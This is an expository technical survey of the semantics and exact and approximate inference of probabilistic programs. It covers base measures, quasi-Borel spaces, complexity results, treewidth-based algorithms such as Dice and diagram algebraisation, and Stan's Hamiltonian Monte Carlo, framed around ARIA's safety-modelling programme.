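Raw weights can give wrong answers. Suppose a sensor has an even chance of being faulty. A working sensor gives a reading spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a faulty one reads exactly 0 or exactly 1, each half the time. If the reading is exactly 1, a typical weighted program gives the working sensor a weight of 1/2 × 1 and the faulty one 1/2 × 1/2, and so computes a 1/3 probability that the sensor is faulty. In fact the sensor is certainly faulty, because a working sensor has probability 0 of reading exactly 1.

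The program has compared a density with a probability. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) gives a coin-flip version of this example, among several in which the usual weights give statistically unsound results. A density is relative to a *base measure*, such as length for continuous quantities or counting for discrete ones, and a fair comparison needs the same base measure in both branches. Choosing it requires knowing how the observed quantity behaves in every branch. This is awkward for a compositional language, since each branch is fine by itself.

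Deriving the common base measure automatically, by carrying the base measure for all the program's random draws through to the observed quantity, can produce a measure that is s-finite but not σ-finite. Such a measure supports no usable density. Saad's simplest example is a program that draws two real numbers and observes only the second. The base measure for the pair is area. The pairs whose second number is between 0 and 1 form an infinitely long strip, which has infinite area, and the same is true of any other interval. A density would have to turn these infinite areas into finite probabilities by multiplication, which is impossible. The s-finite class is large enough for composition, but it includes measures like this one, which cannot support the densities that Bayes' rule needs.

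Saad develops a general method for constructing correct base measures from a program's geometry (in this example, length on the second number works), and proves a version of Bayes' rule that covers loops, branches and mixtures of discrete and continuous values. The approach requires each program to return one observable quantity, and a single observation at the end fixes its value, so programmers can no longer place observations throughout the code. The work, from October 2026, is purely mathematical and has no implementation.

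### Functions as random values

Sometimes the unknown quantity in a model is a whole function, such as the one relating a valve's position to the flow through it. A modeller would like to sample this function at random and then use it like any other.

In measure theory, every set of values comes with a *σ-algebra*, the collection of subsets that count as events and can have probabilities. A function is *measurable* if, for every event in its output, the inputs that map into that event also form an event. Without measurability, the output may have no well-defined distribution. Evaluation is the operation that takes a function $f$ and an input $r$ and returns $f(r)$. In 1961 Robert Aumann proved that no σ-algebra on the set of measurable functions from $\mathbb{R}$ to $\mathbb{R}$ makes evaluation measurable. Drawing a random function is therefore of little use in ordinary measure theory, because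 the result of applying it may have no well-defined distribution.

Roughly, this happens because an event about pairs $(f, r)$ must be built from countably many rectangles, each combining an event about $f$ with an event about $r$. This would put a single limit, the same for every $f$, on how complicated the set of real numbers $r$ with $f(r) = 1$ can be. But for any such limit, there is a measurable function $f$ whose set exceeds it.

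Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, avoid the theorem by starting from random variables and deriving the events from them. They assume that all randomness comes from a random real number. A *quasi-Borel space* is a set $X$ together with a collection $M_X$ of functions from $\mathbb{R}$ to $X$, called its random elements, that meets three conditions:

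1. Every constant function is in $M_X$, so a value can be certain.
2. If $\alpha$ is in $M_X$ and $g$ is a measurable function from $\mathbb{R}$ to $\mathbb{R}$, then $\alpha \circ g$ is in $M_X$. A program may therefore process its random number before using it.
3. If we cut $\mathbb{R}$ into countably many Borel sets (the sets one can build from intervals by taking complements and countable unions) and use a different random element on each, the combined function is in $M_X$. This allows a program to branch.

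A probability distribution on $X$ is a random element of $X$ paired with an ordinary distribution on $\mathbb{R}$. Two such pairs count as the same distribution if they give the same averages. A function from $X$ to $Y$ is allowed, and called a *morphism*, if it turns every random element of $X$ into a random element of $Y$.

The morphisms from $X$ to $Y$ then form a quasi-Borel space themselves. A function $\alpha$ that assigns a morphism to each real number is a random element of this space exactly when the two-input function $(r, x) \mapsto \alpha(r)(x)$ is a morphism. To check that evaluation works, take a random function $\alpha$ and a random input $\beta$. Applying one to the other gives

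$$r \mapsto \alpha(r)(\beta(r)),$$

which is the two-input function applied to the pair $(r, \beta(r))$. That pair is a random element of $\mathbb{R} \times X$, so the result is a random element of $Y$, as required. This doesn't contradict Aumann, because a quasi-Borel space of pairs can have more events than one can build from rectangles.

On the real line and the other well-behaved spaces that statisticians normally use, the morphisms are the measurable functions. Existing models therefore keep their meaning. *Compositional Information Geometry of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) notes that the resulting probability kernels form a Markov category, so the diagrams still apply.

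### A random line

Heunen and colleagues work through a regression program that draws a random straight line and fits it to five data points. The program draws a slope $s$ and an intercept $b$, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and returns the function $f(x) = sx + b$. This defines a distribution on functions, where the random element is the map that takes $(s, b)$ to the line. (A pair of real numbers can serve as the source of randomness, because one can encode it as a single real number.)

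The rest of the program uses only $f$. It observes the values 2.5, 3.8, 4.5, 6.2 and 8.0 at $x = 1, \dots, 5$, each with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The weight of a line is the product of five densities, so a line that passes close to all the points gets a high weight. Normalising gives a new distribution on functions, whose average is roughly $f(x) = 1.34x + 0.96$.

The regression did not strictly need quasi-Borel spaces. Heunen and colleagues acknowledge that it could be done with a distribution on the two numbers $s$ and $b$, and that the posterior calculation really happens at that level. But the five observations would then have to mention $s$ and $b$, and switching from lines to polynomials would mean rewriting them. With functions as values, only the code that defines $f$ changes. This is a convenience in a single regression, but in a large model where one team writes the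 valve's response curve and another uses it, it is close to what ARIA means by a small change to one component staying small.

Language designers use quasi-Borel spaces to give semantics to their languages, as in *GradInf* (2026) for a language that estimates gradients and *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) for one meant to make inference faster. The two repairs can also be combined, since Staton reports that s-finite kernels between quasi-Borel spaces behave well. In *S-Finite Measure Monad on Quasi-Borel Spaces*, Hirata and Minamide (2026) have checked the combined theory and several example programs in the proof assistant Isabelle.

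### Independence and changing types

Safety arguments often depend on two quantities being independent, so it helps if the semantics can express independence directly. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (Ho, Wu and Raad, 2026) interprets a program as a random variable on a sample space that grows as the program runs. Each random draw adds a dimension that is independent of everything so far. The *sheaves* in the title are mathematical structures that keep track of data across changing contexts, in this case sample spaces. The paper uses this semantics to build a logic for proving that if a program's inputs meet one condition, its outputs will meet another.

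They test it on the Box–Muller transform, which takes two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and returns

$$\sqrt{-2\log x}\,\cos(2\pi y) \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{-2\log x}\,\sin(2\pi y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform, the logic can prove that the outputs are independent and normally distributed. It can also prove that the outputs are dependent if the same number is used for both inputs. Such a proof system would catch the mistake of treating two pumps on one power supply as independent, provided the model includes the shared supply. However, the paper's language can draw random numbers but has no command for observing or scoring, so it can't yet express the operator seeing that a pump has stopped.

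*A Convenient Fibration for Dependently-Typed Probability Theory*, by Ahman, Kammar and Møgelberg, also extends quasi-Borel spaces, in this case to allow *dependent types*, types that vary with a value. For example, the type of temperature histories up to time $t$ depends on $t$. The paper replaces a single quasi-Borel space with a family of them, one for each value, and shows how to build functions and distributions over the whole family. An ARIA Safeguarded AI grant supported Kammar, so the paper is one of the programme's published results.

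Their main theorem is that conditional expectation, the average of one quantity given an observation of others, is measurable in the observation map as well as in the quantity being averaged. A model could therefore treat which sensors to install as another input, possibly a random one, and the predictions based on those sensors would still have a well-defined distribution. The theorem can't be formulated in ordinary measure theory, which lacks the necessary space of functions. It requires the space of observations to be *separable*, meaning that a countable list of events can approximate all the others. Finite lists of sensor readings satisfy this automatically, but for a space of whole temperature histories the modeller would have to prove separability.

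Category theory contributes more than notation. Ahman and colleagues explain that quasi-Borel spaces come from a general construction with sheaves, which guarantees that function spaces and dependent types exist. By contrast, Staton's proof that independent lines of a program can be swapped is mostly measure theory.

### What a semantics does for large models

A semantics is useful in practice because it determines when two programs mean the same thing, so people and compilers can safely replace a slow program with a faster one. Suppose a plant model runs a slow weather simulation, then draws the state of the main pump and rejects every run in which the pump hasn't stopped. The pump stops in 2.98% of runs, so most of the weather simulations are wasted. If neither step uses the other's results, Staton's theorem shows that the program can check the pump first and simulate the weather only for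 the runs in which the pump has stopped, which cuts the number of simulations by a factor of about 34.

Vákár and Ong also work out exactly when importance sampling is valid. The main condition is that the sampler can reach every region where the target distribution has positive probability. A program that breaks this rule can converge to a wrong answer, and more samples won't fix it. Rules like these matter more if AI agents write most of the models, since nobody will check every rewrite by hand. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) already uses s-finite kernels in proofs about automatically written programs.

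These guarantees apply to idealised programs. Staton's language treats every measurable function as a built-in command and allows a program to have infinitely many branches. Saad assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Software that rounds numbers needs a further argument to connect it with the idealised program.

A semantics does not compute any numbers. It defines the normalising constant as an integral, but no algorithm can decide in general whether that constant is zero. We can use it to show that a slow program and a fast one are equivalent, but someone still has to find the fast one, if one exists.

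## When exact inference is feasible

Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that exact inference is intractable in general, so some models probably have no fast program for it. This is the sceptics' strongest argument against ARIA's bet. But the proofs concern the hardest possible models, and many real models have a structure that makes exact inference fast.

### The sceptics' argument

Most of the hardness results are about *Bayesian networks*, models in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of a few others. The two-pump model is one. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

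The reason is that a network can encode a logical formula, such as "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $c$)". A fair coin flip sets each of the formula's $n$ variables, and deterministic boxes compute the "and", "or" and "not". The probability that the last box outputs "true" is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, divided by $2^n$. This is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one does is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

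A safety specification usually sets a limit on a probability, so a verifier might only need to decide whether the probability exceeds that limit, without computing its exact value. Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein (2020) note in *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* that this decision is PP-complete for events in a Bayesian network. It is therefore as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a Boolean formula, and at least as hard as any problem in NP. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that computing the probability itself is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments, and that approximating it to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

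Allowing a fixed absolute error helps only in models without observations. There, ten thousand simulated runs usually estimate a probability to within 0.01, however large the network. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no fast method can guarantee an error below 1/2 when the model includes observations, unless P = NP (every problem in NP has a fast solution, which few experts believe). Always answering 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

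The logic puzzle shows why. Given that the formula is true, the approximation method estimates the probability that $a$ is true, with an error below 1/2. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment has $a$ true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the real probability is below one, so some satisfying assignment has $a$ false. We fix $a$ to that value and repeat for $b$. After $n$ rounds, we have a satisfying assignment if there is one.

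Programs that define functions are probably harder still. Holtzen and colleagues prove that exact inference for them is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a huge amount of time. The result holds even for programs that make no random choices, so the extra difficulty comes from the functions. If each function calls the previous one twice, a program of about thirty lines can take a billion steps to run.

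Inference can be hard in realistic models as well as contrived ones. Cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) note in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that inference can amount to reversing one. Suppose a model of a login system draws a random key and applies such a function to it. Inferring the key by conditioning on the output is then the same as breaking the system. This matters for ARIA because cybersecurity is now its main application.

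These results hold whatever notation the model is written in, so a language that covers everything on ARIA's wish list can't have an inference method that is always fast.

### Measurements without noise

With continuous quantities, some conditional probabilities cannot be computed, even given unlimited time. Ackerman and colleagues construct two random variables, $X$ and $N$, that a program can sample together to any accuracy, although no program can compute the distribution of $N$ given $X$.

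Roughly, $N$ picks a computer program at random from a numbered list, and $X$ is a real number whose digits follow a pattern that changes at a position set by the moment when program $N$ halts. A sampler can always generate $X$ to any desired precision, since producing the first thousand digits only takes running program $N$ for about a thousand steps. But computing the conditional distribution of $N$ given all the digits of $X$ would require determining whether each program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general. Ackerman and colleagues also show that the conditional distribution can still be uncomputable when the conditional probabilities are required to vary smoothly with $X$.

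Adding noise to the measurement can make the conditional distribution computable. This works if the observation is $U + E$, where $E is independent noise with a bounded density that a program can compute. The noise blurs the late digits, which held the information about slow programs. Every real sensor has some noise, so a plant model that includes it shouldn't run into the halting problem. However, "computable" means only that a program eventually produces an answer, and the practical obstacle is how long that takes. The conditional probabilities in the logic-puzzle argument are always computable in this sense because the models are finite.

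### Treewidth

The toy weather model shows how structure saves time. A joint table for the weather on 100 days has $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$. But we can find the probability of good weather on the last day by multiplying the first day's distribution by the 2 by 2 weather matrix 99 times, which takes fewer than 600 additions and multiplications. We can forget the earlier day after each step because it affects the future only through the present day.

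*Treewidth* measures how far this trick extends to other diagrams. It is defined on a graph that has a point for each variable and an edge between any two variables that touch the same box. A *tree decomposition* of this graph groups the variables into overlapping bags and arranges the bags in a tree. Any two variables joined by an edge must share a bag, and the bags containing a given variable must form a connected piece of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition.

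The inference algorithm starts at the leaves of the tree and works inwards. At each bag, it builds a table over the bag's variables, sums over those that don't appear in the next bag, and passes the smaller table on. A variable that drops out never appears again, because the bags containing it are connected. If each variable has two values and the treewidth is $k$, no table needs more than $2^{k+1}$ entries. The weather model has bags {day 1, day 2}, {day 2, day 3} and so on, so its treewidth is 1.

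A 30 by 30 grid of binary variables has treewidth 30. Its joint table would have $2^{900}$ entries, but the bags of a tree decomposition need tables of only about two billion entries, which fit in the memory of a good server. For a 60 by 60 grid, the tables would need about $2 \times 10^{18}$ entries. A tree decomposition therefore makes exact inference feasible on much larger grids than a joint table does, but its tables also become unmanageable as the grid grows.

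A shared cause, such as one power supply for a hundred pumps in a row, increases the width by only 1, because we can add it to every bag. Modelling time increases the width more. Suppose there are 30 machines in a row, and each one's next state depends on its own present state and its neighbour's. Over 30 steps, this model contains a grid of about 30 by 30, although the plant is only a line. Variables with many values also make the tables larger. A temperature with 100 levels multiplies a table's size by 100, while a switch multiplies it by 2, so six such temperatures in one bag need a table with $10^{12}$ entries.

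Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method of this kind for Bayesian networks in 1988, before Cooper's hardness result. Finding the best tree decomposition is NP-hard. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, an overview of hardness results, lists the closely related problem of choosing the best variable elimination order. But good approximations exist, and a somewhat worse decomposition still gives the right answer.

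### How Dice compiles a program

Treewidth depends only on which variables connect to which boxes. Dice, a language by Holtzen and colleagues, can also use what is inside the boxes. It handles programs whose variables have finitely many values, and these programs can include functions, observations and loops that run a fixed number of times.

Dice translates a program into a logical formula, with one variable for each coin flip, and stores the probabilities separately as weights. For the two pumps, let $o$ stand for an outage, $m$ for the main pump failing by itself and $b$ for the backup failing by itself. The main pump stops if $o \lor m$ holds and the backup stops if $o \lor b$ holds, so no water flows if

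$$(o \lor m) \land (o \lor b) = o \lor (m \land b).$$

The probability of no flow is the total weight of the assignments that make this formula true. To compute this total without listing the assignments, Dice turns the formula into a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and merges identical parts. Here the flowchart tests $o$ first, then $m$ if there is no outage, then $b$ if the main pump has failed. Working backwards gives a weight of 0.05 at $b$, 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 at $m$, and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0005 = 0.02049 at $o$, as before.

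To handle observations, Dice builds a second formula that describes which runs satisfy them. If an operator sees that the main pump has stopped, this formula is $o \lor m$, with weight 0.0298. The runs in which the backup has also stopped have weight 0.02049, so the probability that the backup has stopped, given that the main pump has, is 0.02049/0.0298, or about 0.69.

Once the flowchart exists, the arithmetic takes time proportional to its size, so the hard part is keeping it small. Combining two flowcharts can multiply their sizes, but the sizes only add if the flowcharts share just one variable and test the variables in a suitable order. A flowchart can also stay small when the treewidth method would be slow. For example, an "or" of 40 inputs, drawn as a single box, puts 41 variables in one bag, but its flowchart needs only 40 tests.

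Holtzen and colleagues tested Dice on standard Bayesian networks from fields such as medicine. They compared it with Ace, a solver specialised for such networks. The table counts the paths that a method would have to explore if it tried every combination of random choices separately:

| Network | Paths | One probability (Dice) | All probabilities (Dice) | All probabilities (Ace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
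| Alarm | $10^{36}$ | 0.03 s | 0.16 s | 0.42 s |
| Hepar2 | $3 \times 10^{69}$ | 0.05 s | 0.16 s | 0.50 s |
| Pigs | $7 \times 10^{492}$ | 0.07 s | 11 s | 1.0 s |
| Munin | $2 \times 10^{1622}$ | 1.9 s | 67 min | 3.5 s |

PSI, an earlier system for exact inference, couldn't find even one probability for any of these four within two hours. These results are good evidence that exact inference can work on more than toy problems. However, Holtzen and colleagues warn that programs with the same meaning can take vastly different amounts of time. Munin takes two seconds for one answer and over an hour for all of them, a difference that a user would not easily guess.

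Dice has a particular weakness with nested functions:

```
f0() = flip(1/2)
f1() = f0() and f0()
f2() = f1() and f1()
...
```

The function $f_n$ returns true only if $2^n$ separate coins all land heads. Dice compiles each function once, but for each call it has to copy the compiled result with fresh variables, since otherwise two calls would share the same coins. For $f_{30}$, Dice needs about a billion variables before it can start calculating. A person would notice that each function's probability is the square of the previous one's and do thirty multiplications.

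### From a diagram to matrices

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation*, found an algorithm that avoids this blow-up by working on the string diagram. Their example is a patient who takes the same medical test twice and gets one positive and one negative result:

```
test(z):  true with probability 0.99 if z is true,
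          true with probability 0.02 otherwise

x  = flip(0.0001)
t1 = test(x)
t2 = test(x)
observe t1 and not t2
return x
```

Here `x` records whether the patient has the disease. Both tests use the same `x`, but each makes its own errors. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Draw each function as a diagram, with a box for every elementary operation. Written out fully, `test` has six boxes (two coin flips, a "not", two "ands" and an "or") and seven variables.
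2. Connect the variables that touch the same box, and find a tree decomposition of the resulting graph. The treewidth is 2 for `test` and also for the main program. An existing algorithm finds a decomposition of width at most $2k+1$ when the treewidth is $k$.
3. Use the tree to sort the boxes into clusters, then clusters of clusters, so that each cluster shares only a few variables with the rest of the diagram.
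4. Write the diagram as an algebraic term, one cluster at a time, using sequential composition, parallel composition and standard pieces such as copying. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg call this *algebraisation*. The width of a term is the largest number of inputs and outputs, counted together, of any part of it.
5. Replace each box by its matrix and evaluate the term. A part with $p$ inputs and $q$ outputs becomes a matrix with $2^{p+q}$ entries, so a term of low width never produces a large matrix.
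6. Where one function calls another, reuse the called function's result.

For `test`, the outcome is a small table:

| Patient | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Infected | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The main program uses this table twice. A healthy patient gets a positive and then a negative result with probability 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and an infected one with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.9999 × 0.0196 = 0.01959804 for healthy and 0.0001 × 0.0099 = 0.00000099 for infected. Their sum, about 0.0196, is the *acceptance probability*, the chance that a run satisfies the observation. Dividing the infected value by this sum gives a posterior probability of disease of about $5.05 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly half the prior.

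Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg prove that the running time is at most proportional to

$$(LMN)^3 \cdot d^2 \cdot \log_2^3(2/p_{\text{acc}}) \cdot 2^{O(k)}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | One plus the largest number of different functions that any function calls | 2 |
| $M$ | Number of functions, including the main program | 2 |
| $N$ | One plus the largest number of boxes in any function | 7 |
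| $d$ | Number of binary digits wanted in the answer | The user's choice |
| $p_{\text{acc}}$ | Acceptance probability | 0.0196 |
| $k$ | Largest treewidth of any function's diagram | 2 |

The expression $2^{O(k)}$ means 2 to the power of some constant times $k$. Only the treewidth appears in an exponent, so if it stays below a fixed value, the time grows polynomially with the size of the program. High accuracy takes little extra computation. The answer has an absolute error of at most $2^{-(d+1)}$, so checking a limit of one in a million takes 20 binary digits and a few more for a margin. Rare observations also add little computation, because the time depends on the acceptance probability $p_{\text{acc}}$ only through its logarithm, whereas a simulation that discards every run that fails the observation would need about $1/p_{\text{acc}}$ runs for each one it keeps. Nested functions can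 make $p_{\text{acc}}$ so small that even its logarithm is huge, but this can't happen if the nesting depth has a fixed limit.

On the doubling functions, the algorithm needs only one small calculation for each function, which is exponentially better than Dice. But Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg report no implementation and leave open whether the method helps in practice. The large constants are a reason to doubt that it does. Their proof bounds the width of the term by $10(4k + 4 + a)$, where $a$ is the largest number of inputs and outputs of any box. For `test`, with $k = 2$ and $a = 3$, this is 150, and a matrix with $2^{150}$ entries is far too large to store. Actual terms should be much narrower (the paper illustrates one of width 4), but only experiments can show how narrow they are on large programs.

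The version published in July 2026 incorrectly stated that treewidth alone controls the width of the term. A counterexample is a box that takes the same variable as input many times, since the graph then has only two points but the box still needs a large matrix. A revision in September corrected this and several other errors, and the main theorems still hold with small changes.

### Equal diagrams with unequal costs

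A string diagram doesn't specify the order of computation, which matters a great deal for speed. Suppose $f$ feeds into $g$, and beside them $f'$ feeds into $g'$, with no wires between the two pairs. One can put $f$ beside $f'$ and $g$ beside $g'$ and then connect the results, or connect each pair first and put the results side by side. Both give the same diagram and the same kernel. But if every box has ten inputs and ten outputs, all two-valued, the first order means multiplying matrices with $2^{20}$ rows and columns, which takes about $10^{18}$ multiplications by the usual method. The second takes about two billion if one keeps the two results separate.

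Di Lavore and Sobociński (2022), in *Monoidal Width: Unifying Tree Width, Path Width and Branch Width*, turn this observation into a measure. Each way of building a diagram has a width, which is the largest number of wires along which it joins two parts in sequence (elementary boxes have widths of their own). Placing parts side by side does not increase the width. The *monoidal width* of the diagram is the smallest width among all the ways to build it. For example, a diagram can branch repeatedly until $2^n$ wires run side by side and then merge them again in the mirror image of the branching. Joining its two halves at the middle gives a width of $2^n$, but building it from the inside out never joins parts along more than two wires.

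Their longer paper, *Monoidal Width* (2023), shows that this definition reproduces treewidth, up to constant factors, when the diagrams are a certain kind of graph. With another kind, it reproduces *rank width*, which stays low for some densely connected graphs. If every point in a graph is connected to every other, the treewidth grows with the graph but the rank width is 1, because the pattern of connections is simple. A measure that stays low for dense models with simple patterns of connections could be valuable, since treewidth methods fail on dense models.

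So far this is only a hope. Di Lavore and Sobociński admit that they don't yet have strong arguments for preferring monoidal width to the existing measures. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg leave it to further research whether the theory could help their algorithm. Their own measure assigns a weight to placing parts side by side, which is necessary if a program is going to write out the joint matrix. They also note that DisCoPy, a Python toolkit for string diagrams, evaluates diagrams without trying to keep the width low.

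### Counts without an upper limit

Dice and the matrix method both need variables with finitely many values. *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Geißler and Winkler, 2025) handles some variables that can be any whole number, such as the number of insurance claims a customer makes. It represents a distribution as a *weighted automaton*, a network of states with weighted arrows between them, some of which add 1 to a variable. The probability that the variable equals 5 is the total weight of the paths that add 1 exactly five times. Arrows can loop back, so a finite network can describe infinitely many values.

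In one example, 90% of customers are low-risk and make one claim on average, and the rest are high-risk and make two. An employee notices that a customer has made at least two claims. In this model, low-risk customers do so with probability 1/4 and high-risk customers with probability 1/2, so the weights are 0.9 × 1/4 = 9/40 and 0.1 × 1/2 = 2/40. The probability that the customer is high-risk is therefore exactly 2/11. A method that went through the possible numbers of claims one by one would have to stop at some point, so it could only approximate this answer.

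Each instruction of the program corresponds to an operation on automata. Adding a random amount to a variable attaches one automaton to the end of another, and an observation combines the automaton with a second one that accepts only the permitted values. The method is compositional, although Geißler and Winkler didn't need category theory for it. It covers only programs without loops whose tests compare variables with constants, not with other variables. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the program.

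### Conditioning by redrawing

A diagram can also help a person work out a conditional probability. Jacobs and colleagues show normalisation by drawing a shaded box around the part of the diagram whose weights should be rescaled to add up to 1. Moving the box carelessly changes the answer, as happened when the main pump's component normalised its own output. Jacobs and colleagues collect rules for moving a box safely and add a new rule for removing one.

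Suppose we want a kernel that takes the observed state of the main pump and returns the distribution of the backup's state. At first, the shaded box surrounds the whole diagram, and the main pump's output wire bends to become an input. The backup is an ordinary kernel that acts after everything else, and one rule lets us move such a kernel outside the box. The power supply and the main pump remain inside. We can redraw these in the opposite direction, as a random state of the main pump followed by a kernel that infers the state of the power supply from it. This inferring kernel is also ordinary, so it moves outside too.

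The box now contains only a comparison between the observed state of the main pump and a randomly drawn one. Once we normalise, this comparison passes the observation through unchanged, provided that the random draw could have taken any value. We can therefore erase the box by the removal rule. This leaves two ordinary kernels in a row. If the main pump is stopped, there is an outage with probability 0.67, and the backup is down with probability 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.05 = 0.69. If the main pump is running, there is no outage, and the backup is down with probability 0.05.

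Jacobs and colleagues do the same with part of a well-known medical network for diagnosing newborns. They derive one kernel that predicts the oxygen level in the lower body from two observations. Its answers for all six combinations of observations match those from six separate queries to standard software. The kernel also makes it easy to see that carbon dioxide, one of the two observations, hardly affects the prediction. Someone could compute such a kernel in advance and look up answers when needed.

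Tabulating the posterior for every possible set of readings works well for two observations. For 40 two-valued sensors, the table would have about $10^{12}$ rows, so it would be better to condition only on the readings that actually occur. Reversing the diagram's arrows also requires Bayes' rule at each step, and the diagram doesn't make that calculation any easier. The rules for rearranging diagrams are better suited to proving that a rearranged model has the same meaning.

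### What the diagrams add

Diagrams have not made exact inference feasible for many more ordinary Bayesian networks than Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's approach did in 1988. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's algorithm differs from the standard one in its details, but it relies on an existing treewidth algorithm for the hardest step, and the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the treewidth.

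The main gain is for programs with functions, for which no earlier algorithm had a comparable guarantee. A programmer could have thought of storing a table for each function without category theory, but the algebra made it straightforward to prove that substituting the pieces gives the right answer. Programs with functions are also the most relevant to ARIA, because people who build large models will want to define a component, such as a pump, once and use it many times.

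The method is also general, because the algebraic term doesn't depend on the numbers being probabilities. If we replace addition with taking the minimum, and multiplication with addition, the same method can find the cheapest way to attack a computer system from a diagram of the possible attacks. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg say that no one had previously described an algorithm with this kind of guarantee for that problem. The method also covers a common type of database query, which makes ARIA's comparison with SQL somewhat more reasonable. Like inference, large queries are hard in general but become easy when treewidth is low.

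Whether all this is enough depends on the treewidth of the models people will write. It seems likely to be low for a fault tree with a few shared causes, and high for a plant in which many components affect each other over a long period. A modelling language could at least estimate the treewidth from the diagram before any calculation starts. Its users would then know whether to expect an exact answer. If not, they could redesign the model, perhaps by adding boundaries that few wires cross, or accept a bound.

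## How Stan, Pyro and similar systems compute answers

Most people who fit probability models use approximate inference. They write the model in a probabilistic programming language, and the system either draws samples from the posterior (the distribution of the unknown quantities given the data) or searches for a simpler distribution close to it. Sceptics of ARIA's bet point to these systems because they are fast and popular. *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (2018) calls Stan "perhaps the most widely used" language of this kind, and *GenSBI* (2026) reports that physicists and statisticians have widely adopted a newer one, NumPyro.

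### Stan and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Stan program defines a single function, the logarithm of a probability density over a fixed list of real-valued parameters. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate how often a pump fails, from $k$ failures in $n$ starts:

```
data {
  int n;
  int k;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> p;
}
model {
  p ~ beta(1, 99);
  k ~ binomial(n, p);
}
```

The first line of the model gives the failure probability $p$ a prior distribution with a mean of 1%. The log density of $p$ given the data is then

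$$k \log p + (n - k + 98)\log(1-p) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant contains the normalising integral, which is usually the intractable part of Bayes' rule. Stan never computes this integral, because its sampler uses only slopes and differences of the log density.

That sampler is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which produces each draw by randomly changing the previous one, in such a way that the draws follow the posterior in the long run. Stan's version, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, treats the current parameter values $\theta$ as the position of a ball on a landscape. The height of the landscape is minus the log density, so likely values lie in the valleys. Stan's *MCMC Sampling*, a chapter of its reference manual, gives the steps for one draw. For a ball of mass 1 they are:

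1. Give the ball a random momentum $\rho$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.
2. Simulate its motion in short *leapfrog* steps of length $\epsilon$. Each one changes the momentum by $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla \log p(\theta)$, then the position by $\epsilon\rho$, then the momentum again by $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla \log p(\theta)$ at the new position.
3. Compare the energy $H = -\log p(\theta) + \rho^2/2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise repeat the old one.

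For example, suppose the target is the standard normal distribution, whose log density has slope $-\theta$. The sampler starts at $\theta = 1$ with momentum 0.5 and takes one step with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The momentum falls to 0.25, the position moves to 1.125, and the momentum falls again to about −0.03. The energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.99. If the simulation were perfect, it would conserve energy and the sampler would accept every move, so the third step only corrects for numerical error.

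Following the slope lets the ball travel a long way and still end up somewhere plausible, even with thousands of parameters. But the ball hardly moves if the sampler takes too few leapfrog steps, and it may roll back to where it started if the sampler takes too many. The *no-U-turn* rule decides when to stop. The sampler keeps doubling the length of the path, each time extending it forwards or backwards in time at random, until the two ends begin to approach each other. By default it stops after ten doublings, or 1,023 leapfrog steps, even if they haven't. It then picks a point on the path at random, favouring points with high density and points from the most recent doubling. During a warm-up period, Stan also tunes the step length and the masses.

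### Discrete quantities in Stan

A switch that is either on or off has no slope, so Stan can't sample it. Instead, users have to sum over the discrete values themselves. Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters* does this for British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, where the yearly rate changes from $e$ to $l$ in some unknown year $s$. With $D_t$ for the number of disasters in year $t$, and $T = 112$ years, the probability of the data is

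$$p(D \mid e, l) = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \frac{1}{T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \text{Poisson}(D_t \mid e \text{ if } t < s, \text{ otherwise } l).$$

The modeler writes the sum over $s$ by hand, which makes inference over $s$ exact, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples $e$ and $l$. Computing the sum directly takes about $T^2$ operations. A user, Luke Wiklendt, found a version that reuses partial sums and takes about $T$ operations, which made the program 20 times faster on this data set. The number of operations grows as $T^2$ with two change points and $T^3$ with three.

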